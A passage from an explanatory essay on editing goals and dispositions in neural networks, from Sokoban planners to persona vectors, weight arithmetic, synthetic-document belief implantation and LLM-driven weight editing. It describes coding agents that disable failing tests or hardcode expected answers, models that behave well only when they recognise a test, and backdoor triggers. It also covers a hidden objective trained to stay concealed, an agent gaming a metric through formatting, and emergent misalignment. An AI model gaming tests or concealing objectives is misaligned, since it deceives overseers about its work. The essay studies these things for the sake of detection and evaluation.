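| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

An edit counted as a success only if all the boxes still ended up on targets, so these edits changed the agent's route and not its goal.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested similar edits on harder levels, using a network with 1.29 million parameters. Their edits to a box's direction worked in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% if success in any of the three alternative directions counted. Their edits to the next target, which are closer to changing a goal, worked in only 4.6% of cases, or 13.2% when they counted the best of the alternatives.

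When the researchers stopped forcing a bad plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and followed it. The mushroom argument predicts this recovery, because the edits had interfered with how the agent pursued its goal but had not changed the goal itself.

The 2024 paper found no sign that the network compares several plans by their value, though its authors had low confidence in this result. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined the network's 96 channels directly and classed 59 of them as storing planned moves. Clearing the memory of these channels at each step lowered the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Edits to the channels for box and agent movements changed the agent's next move as intended 88.1% of the time.

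They also traced how the weights build a plan. Some weights extend routes from the boxes and the targets, while negative signals spread back from obstacles along routes that can't work. When two routes conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. They confirmed parts of this account by editing weights. When they deleted the connections that let two directions suppress each other, both routes stayed active. When they multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level.

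Taufeeque and colleagues conclude from this evidence that their network is a mesa-optimizer, a system that has learned to pursue a goal through internal reasoning. That seems fair, because the network builds routes and selects among them. The evidence also gives some support to Wentworth's second premise, because the routes start partly from the target squares, so a target's position acts as an input.

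But the agent also tends to choose short routes, and this preference has no separate representation to overwrite. Training penalised every step, yet the planning channels don't represent a route's length. The planning process usually selects shorter routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, so changing the preference would require changing the process itself.

### From small networks to language models

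Several things made these goals easier to find than a language model's would be. The researchers could see the outcome, which was reaching the cheese or getting boxes onto targets, and knew in advance what to look for. The networks were tiny. Even Llama 3.1 8B has over 2,000 times as many parameters as the maze agent. Their channels followed the layout of the board, so a planned move or a piece of cheese showed up in the matching part of a grid. Even with these advantages, Mini and colleagues didn't find everything that tracked the cheese.

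Someone looking for the mushroom chatbot's aim would have no such map and wouldn't know whether the aim existed. She would also need an equivalent of the decision square, such as conversations in which a chatbot that aimed to poison people would answer differently from one that aimed only to help.

A network may not contain a single goal to find. In 2025 Taufeeque and colleagues wrote that it was unresolved whether modern AI agents optimise a goal internally. They cite earlier work arguing that transformers perform a form of optimisation when they learn linear regression from examples in a prompt, but they don't count this as agent behaviour. They also note that research on large language models has mostly explained simpler algorithms than the one in their Sokoban network. Explanations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku cover many behaviours, but each is valid only for the prompt on which researchers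 tested it.

Users give agents built on language models a target by stating it in the prompt, so a developer can move a coding agent to a different program by changing the instruction. That doesn't help if the agent disables failing tests regardless of the instruction. To redirect that agent from the inside, the developer would have to find what makes it pursue passing tests when asked for a working program, which might be one stored goal or many separate habits. Steering and persona vectors, which shift a model's general tendencies, can be used without knowing which it is.

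## Changing the dispositions of a language model and checking the change

A developer who can't find a goal inside a language model can still try to change how it tends to behave. For example, she might want it to stop flattering users, or a coding agent to stop switching off the tests its programs fail. Changing a disposition requires only a way to measure it, while retargeting a search requires a search process and a target that someone can overwrite.

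### Fact editors on toxicity and bias

In 2024 two groups tried using fact-editing tools to change dispositions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, worked on toxicity, meaning unsafe answers to harmful questions, such as where to sell stolen art. They wrote 540 harmful questions and combined them with 48 jailbreak prompts. A long jailbreak has no clear subject for a fact editor to locate, so their method, DINM, compares the model's states on a safe and an unsafe response and picks the layer where the two differ most. It then trains only the output vectors of that layer's feed-forward neurons to make the safe response more likely, with a penalty for changing the answer to an ordinary question.

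Each edit used a single example. The table shows scores before and after editing. The first column is the average over four tests on variations of the harmful prompt.

| Model | Safe responses (%) | Knowledge questions | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 43.5 → 86.7 | 55.2 → 53.4 | 22.3 → 20.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 47.3 → 96.8 | 51.2 → 47.5 | 16.4 → 13.0 |

Editing with one example changed the responses to many questions and jailbreaks that the example didn't contain, a much broader effect than editing one fact about a virus would have. But both models also wrote less fluently, and Mistral's summarisation score fell by a fifth. DINM also adds an instruction to every query, which Wang and colleagues say helps the model reject unsafe requests to some extent, so the change to the weights may not account for all of the improvement in safety.

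Social bias was harder to edit. *Potential and Challenges of Model Editing for Social Debiasing* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used pairs of sentences in which one was more stereotyped, and counted an edit as successful if the other became the more probable of the two. ROME succeeded on 95.8% of single edits to Llama 2 7B and rarely changed the model's predictions on unrelated facts. However, the edits mostly favoured one particular wording. Every paraphrase of the less stereotyped sentence was more probable than the stereotyped sentence and its paraphrases in only 5% of cases. This test is strict, because a single weak paraphrase fails it, but the gap between 95.8% and 5% is very large.

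Making many edits in a row caused the same problem as it does with facts. After hundreds of edits, only about 40% of the edited pairs were still correct, except with SERAC, which stores its edits in a separate memory and doesn't change the model's weights. Yan and colleagues did find some generalization across types of bias, since edits about race also reduced bias about professions.

### Persona vectors

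A persona vector is a direction in the residual stream that goes with a trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues, in Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025), showed how to compute one from the trait's name and a short description. They tested traits they called evil, sycophancy and hallucination on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model writes pairs of opposite instructions, for instance to flatter the user and to be frank, along with questions on which the trait could show.
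2. The target model answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. Another model scores the answers for the trait, and the procedure discards those that didn't follow their instruction.
3. For each layer, the procedure averages the activations over the remaining answers of each kind and subtracts:
$$v = \bar h_{\text{with trait}} - \bar h_{\text{without trait}}.$$
4. The researchers choose the layer where adding $v$ changes the model's behaviour most.

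Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and the average state is (1.0, 1.2) in flattering answers and (0.2, 1.0) in frank ones. The difference between these averages is $v = (0.8, 0.2)$. To monitor the model, we measure how far a new state extends along $v$. The flattering average extends 1.26 and the frank average 0.44. A state of (0.9, 1.1) extends 1.14, which is closer to the flattering average and suggests that the model is about to flatter. To change the behaviour, we replace each state $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where a positive $\alpha$ adds the trait and a negative one removes it.

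Before the model began its answer, the projection of the last prompt token's activation onto the vector already correlated with the trait in the answer at 0.75 to 0.83. Much of this correlation came from distinguishing prompts that openly encouraged or discouraged the trait, and the vectors were less reliable for subtle differences.

In their main experiment, Chen, Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on data that displayed a trait, and on data that merely contained errors, such as wrong solutions to maths problems. How far a model moved along a persona vector during training correlated with how strongly it later expressed the trait, with coefficients of 0.76 to 0.97. Subtracting the vector after training reduced the trait, but strong subtraction also lowered MMLU scores.

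Counterintuitively, the researchers got better results by adding the vector during training. If the vector already supplies the trait, training pushes the weights less toward producing it. When the researchers then left the vector out, the model showed less of the trait than after ordinary training and kept more of its general ability. Although the vector is added to the activations only temporarily, it makes a lasting difference to the weights.

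These methods work only if instructions can make the model show the trait. A developer could tell a coding agent to pass the tests by any means in some runs and to repair the program in others, then subtract the activations in the second set of runs from those in the first to get a direction. She would still have to check that the same direction is active when the agent switches off tests without being told to.

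### Arithmetic on weights

The subtraction can also be done on the weights themselves. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues fine-tuned a model and took the difference between its new and old weights, which they called a task vector:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_0, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 + \lambda\tau.$$

A negative $\lambda$ moves the model away from what the fine-tuning taught. "Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original weights. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9.

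A task vector also contains whatever else the model learned from the training text, such as the text's typical length and format. Fierro and Roger deal with this in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025) by fine-tuning two copies of a model, one towards a behaviour and one towards its opposite, and subtracting the second copy's weight changes from the first's. If training towards flattery changes two weights by (0.5, 0.3) and training towards frankness changes them by (−0.3, 0.3), the difference is (0.8, 0). The second weight changed equally in both copies, probably for reasons unrelated to flattery, so its change cancels.

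Fierro and Roger used these directions to reduce sycophancy and, as an experiment, to make models misaligned. Up to the point where general abilities began to suffer, the edits often carried over to unfamiliar kinds of prompt better than adding a vector to the activations did. One likely reason is that the effect of a weight change depends on the input, while a steering vector adds the same thing everywhere. The method also partly reversed sycophancy that models had picked up while learning another task, and preserved most of their gains on that task.

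Editing the weights has a practical advantage over steering for a developer who plans to release a model, because the edit needs no extra code at run time. However, it requires training two copies of the model on examples of the behaviour and its opposite, and those examples determine what the direction represents.

### Training on synthetic documents

A model's behaviour also depends on what it takes to be true. Wang, Griffin and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (2025), changed this by training on invented documents:

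1. Write a description of a world in which the chosen claim is true.
2. Have a language model extract the key facts and propose many kinds of document that such a world would contain, such as news reports, textbook chapters and forum posts.
3. Have it write the documents, then check and revise them.
4. Train the target model to predict the documents, as in its original training.
5. Ask about the claim directly, indirectly and under pressure to reconsider.

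Training a model on the documents implanted all but the most implausible claims. The documents state each claim in many contexts and spell out its consequences, which a fact edit does not do.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues examined how firmly models hold such beliefs in *Believe It or Not* (2025). They tested whether a model uses an implanted claim in problems several steps removed from it, whether the model maintains the claim when challenged, and whether probes of the activations can distinguish the claim from what the model learned in its original training. Training on synthetic documents often implanted beliefs deeply, while prompting and editing weights directly, including with AlphaEdit, did not. But claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained brittle even after training on synthetic documents, and the probes could distinguish them from real knowledge.

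Changing a model's beliefs can change its behaviour considerably without changing its goals. If a coding agent comes to believe that engineers inspect every change to the tests, it may stop disabling tests. But its goal could still be to pass them, in which case it would start disabling them again once it learned that nobody inspects the changes. Training on documents is therefore better suited to changing a model's expectations than its goals, unless the documents describe the model itself and it comes to act as described.

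### Rewriting a model's preferences as a whole

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) has a more ambitious target, a model's preferences across hundreds of outcomes. The researchers ask a model again and again which of two outcomes it prefers, then fit a scale on which each outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$. The probability that the model prefers $x$ to $y$ is

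$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ 84% of the time. Larger models gave answers that fitted such a scale better, which the researchers read as a sign that value systems emerge with scale.

To change the preferences of Llama 3.1 8B, researchers simulated an assembly of citizens with a language model, recorded how the assembly divided on each comparison, and fine-tuned Llama to answer in the same proportions. Its preferences also moved towards the assembly's on comparisons outside the training set, and its political bias fell.

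This comes closest to editing a whole set of values, but the evidence consists of answers to forced-choice questions. A model could learn to answer such questions as a citizens' assembly would and still act as before when carrying out tasks. For example, the coding agent might say that it prefers working software to passing tests, yet still write code that only passes the tests.

### Emergent misalignment

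Narrow training can change broad behaviour by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing a security hole that the answer didn't mention. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none.

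Two control groups help to explain this. Models trained on secure code didn't become misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user's request in the examples gave a harmless reason for it, such as a class on computer security. The misalignment evidently came from training on examples in which the assistant harmed users by giving them insecure code they hadn't asked for, rather than from the code alone.

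On one reading, if a few thousand programming examples can shift a model's answers about politics and family life, those answers must have something in common inside the model, and a developer might be able to shift it in the opposite direction. Other results fit this reading. Flawed training data moved models along the evil persona vector, and Fierro and Roger give preliminary evidence that their direction for evil behaviour resembles the weight changes in misaligned models.

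The other reading is a warning about side effects. Someone who fine-tunes a model for one job and tests it only on that job wouldn't notice changes in the rest of its behavior. Both readings can be true, but the second has more immediate consequences, since it means a developer should measure traits she didn't intend to change after any narrow edit. The first reading needs a qualification, because the altered GPT-4o still answered most questions normally. Fine-tuning changed a fifth of its answers on selected questions, which is not complete control over a disposition.

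### Language models that edit weights

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT proposed letting one language model edit another's weights directly, without gradients, in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, the weights of smaller networks and asked it to read, repair or write them. Their best-known repair was to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model that often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. Astra traced the repetition to a direction written by two feed-forward blocks and subtracted it, changing 0.016% of the weights. According to a summary in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026), Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, rose from 21.0% to 62.3%.

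The edit improved both mathematics and obedience by removing one fault, repetition, that had spoiled answers of every kind. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself, Astra raised the mathematics score only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, reports the MIT group's conclusion that such edits can remove an obstacle to an ability the model already has but may not give it an ability it lacks.

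Kundu repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, whose edits raised Qwen's mathematics score from 6.7% to 58.1%. These edits worked quite differently from the earlier ones. They changed the scores of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the model's reasoning, and rescaled the final layer, which makes the choice of tokens more random. The rescaling alone accounted for about a third of the gain in mathematics and nearly all of the gain in following instructions. A user could have got the gains from rescaling by changing the temperature, an ordinary setting that controls randomness.

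Results also vary between attempts. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Astra search for weight edits 16 times, across seven benchmarks and two sizes of Qwen3.5. Three searches aimed at mathematics in the same small model raised its score by 29.5, 5.0 and 27.3 points. The first changed only 1,023 weights and also raised the score on science problems by 20 points. A search aimed at scientific coding raised the score from 11% to 50% on the problems used to develop the edit, but the score on new problems stayed at zero. Astra kept the original weights in six of the 16 searches.

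A higher score may also reflect something other than the intended change. In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) asked an agent built on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to improve a small mathematical language model's solutions to differential equations. The score measured how closely the written answer matched a reference. It rose by 24–32% on one type of equation and roughly doubled on another, but the share of correct solutions didn't change, because the agent had taught the model to write its formulas in the reference's style. The model did improve at classifying emotions, where the score measured the intended ability, although standard procedures achieved much of the same improvement once the place to edit was specified.

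Few of these experiments concern dispositions. The closest is in von Csefalvay, Doma and colleagues (2026), in *IWIBench*, who asked ten configurations of editor models to make ten kinds of change to Gemma 3 4B. One kind was resistance to false suggestions. If a user insists that 26 + 52 is 75, the edited model should disagree and give the right sum, but it should still accept correct suggestions. The reward for an edit is

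$$\text{reward} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{e-b}{1-b}\right) r,$$

where $b$ and $e$ are the shares of successful answers before and after, and $r$ is the share of control questions that the model still gets right. The best editor, a version of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, averaged 0.50 on resistance to false suggestions, and Astra 0.29. A score of 1 would mean that the edit repaired every failure without damage.

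Getting halfway is respectable for a change in behaviour made without gradients, though each average comes from only three attempts. Changes to vocabulary went better. Four of the ten configurations passed every test of giving a word a new meaning, such as making "saffron" mean a cube. No configuration made Gemma answer in a structured data format by default. One edit by Astra worked on the practice prompts but failed on all 64 test prompts, which asked for the same thing in different words. Von Csefalvay and colleagues describe the technique as a selective editing tool, not a general rewriter of behaviour.

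*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) has 42 tasks, including repairing sycophancy. No agent came close to a solution fitted with gradients on the tasks of repairing a language model. The Claude models tested also did no better than guessing at telling impossible edits from difficult ones, which is a serious weakness in an editor that has to decide when to stop.

Other work has edited language models to do single tasks. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) gives the editor sixteen examples of a task and has it write the task into the weights, so that the model can do it without examples in the prompt. Recognising a disposition from weights may be easier than changing it. Given only the weights of two copies of Gemma 3 270M, Astra failed in four attempts to identify which had been trained to be sycophantic. But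 in Kundu's replication, which used new copies and included the embedding, Claude was right six times out of six.

The networks in these experiments are thousands of times smaller than Astra. Fazl Barez, who was not involved in the MIT work, said the ability probably comes from training on earlier experiments in which people did the same thing (*AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, Hindustan Times, 2026). So far the broadest gains have come from removing a single fault or adjusting the output, and nobody has used the technique to replace a language model's goal.

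### Why changed behaviour does not prove a changed goal

An experiment on tiny networks shows that a successful edit can be misleading. Ji (2026), in *Can Weight-Space Programming Alter Learned Ethical Priorities?*, trained networks to choose between two workshops, one that a group had promised to run and one that would help more people. The networks always chose the promised workshop. They could also answer two factual questions, which workshop was promised and which would help more people. The choice and the two factual questions each had a separate column of weights.

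The edit copied the column for "which helps more people" into the column for "which should the group choose". Across 12 networks, the share of conflicts decided in favour of the larger group rose from 0% to 100%, and all factual answers remained correct. By the usual standards, the edit had changed the networks' priority from keeping promises to helping more people.

The edited networks' answers no longer balanced the promise against the number of people helped. Ji showed this by scoring the same answers against a subtler policy, under which a promise should be broken only if the other workshop helps at least three more people. The networks met this policy in every case where the difference was large and in none where it was small, which means they broke the promise either way.

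A second set of networks did weigh the two considerations. They gave each workshop the score

$$n + w,$$

where $n$ is the number of people it helps and $w$ is 0 without a promise, about 12 for an ordinary promise and about 24 for a formal pledge. Lowering the weight of a promise to 2.5 gives a promised workshop for three people a score of 5.5. It then beats a workshop for five and loses to one for six. With this edit, the networks chose the larger group in all the conflicts where an ordinary promise should give way, and kept small-gap promises as often as before. Ji could make the edit because the design put the priority into a single visible weight. Nobody knows of such a weight in a large language model.

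The same difficulty arises if the coding agent stops switching off failing tests after an edit. Several different changes would produce that result, and each would show up in a different situation.

| What the edit may have changed | A situation that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The goal, from passing tests to a working program | The agent finds a bug that no test covers, and repairs it |
| One action only | The agent leaves the tests on but writes code that recognises their inputs and returns the expected answers |
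| A belief that someone checks its work | The agent reads a message saying that nobody will review the code |
| Behaviour during evaluations only | The job looks like ordinary work |

Even the first result is inconclusive, because an agent may repair the bug out of a habit that fails in other situations. Evidence for a new goal has to come from many situations, preferably ones where the old goal, the new goal and the likely shortcuts each lead to a different action.

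### How to test the change

The test situations should differ from those used to make the edit. The evaluator should at least use new wordings, as the failure on Astra's 64 test prompts shows. For a disposition, the evaluator should also change the task, the kind of user and the model's incentives. For example, if an edit against flattery was made with essays and poems, the evaluator could test it on business plans, medical worries and a user who gets angry.

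Long tasks matter because rare failures add up. Suppose an evaluator runs 300 short tests and sees no failure. The true failure rate could still be about 1%, since a model with that rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time. If the agent makes 200 similar decisions in a real job, the probability of at least one failure is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\%.$$

A long job also gives the agent time to run into obstacles, and it is most likely to switch off a test after several legitimate repairs have failed. Hu and colleagues note that nobody has systematically tested weight edits by language models on long reasoning or complex agent tasks.

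Further training can undo a change in disposition, just as it can restore removed knowledge. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026), language models wrote networks that could play an unpublished game, and a single update with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, destroyed most of one network's success. That network was not a language model, and a network trained in the ordinary way might be sturdier. Still, a developer who edits a model and then trains it for other work should repeat her tests afterwards. She should also train the unedited model on the same data, because the insecure code experiment shows that such data can shift a disposition even without the edit.

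A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Betley, Tan and colleagues built an extreme example, a model that gave misaligned answers when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt and seemed normal otherwise. An evaluator who didn't know the trigger would have judged the model safe. Evaluators can look for remarks about being tested in a model's written reasoning, though the absence of such remarks proves little, since a model can use information it doesn't mention. They can also compare how the model behaves on obviously artificial tasks and on copies of real ones. Another method is to compute a vector for the difference between test prompts and ordinary prompts, as for a persona, and subtract it while the model runs. If the model then behaves worse, and subtracting random vectors of the same length has no such effect, its good behaviour probably depended on recognising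 the test.

The most demanding check so far is a blind audit. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted an objective in a model and asked other people to find it. They first trained the model on synthetic documents about invented flaws in reward models, the systems that score an assistant's answers during training. One such flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit some of these flaws, and it also exploited others that it knew only from the documents. The researchers then trained it not to admit to any of this.

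Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the objective was. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data found it, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and prompts designed to elicit it. The fourth team could only send prompts, and did not find it. The training data gave the successful teams an advantage because it contained documents that described the model's flaws. A goal that arose by itself in ordinary training may not be described in the data.

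A developer could use the same design to judge an edit. She would plant an objective, try to remove it, and give auditors the edited and unedited copies without saying which is which. If they find the objective in both, the edit has failed, however well the edited copy behaves in ordinary tests. If they find it only in the unedited copy, that is good evidence that the edit worked, at least for objectives planted in this way. If they find it in neither, the audit was too weak to show whether the edit worked.
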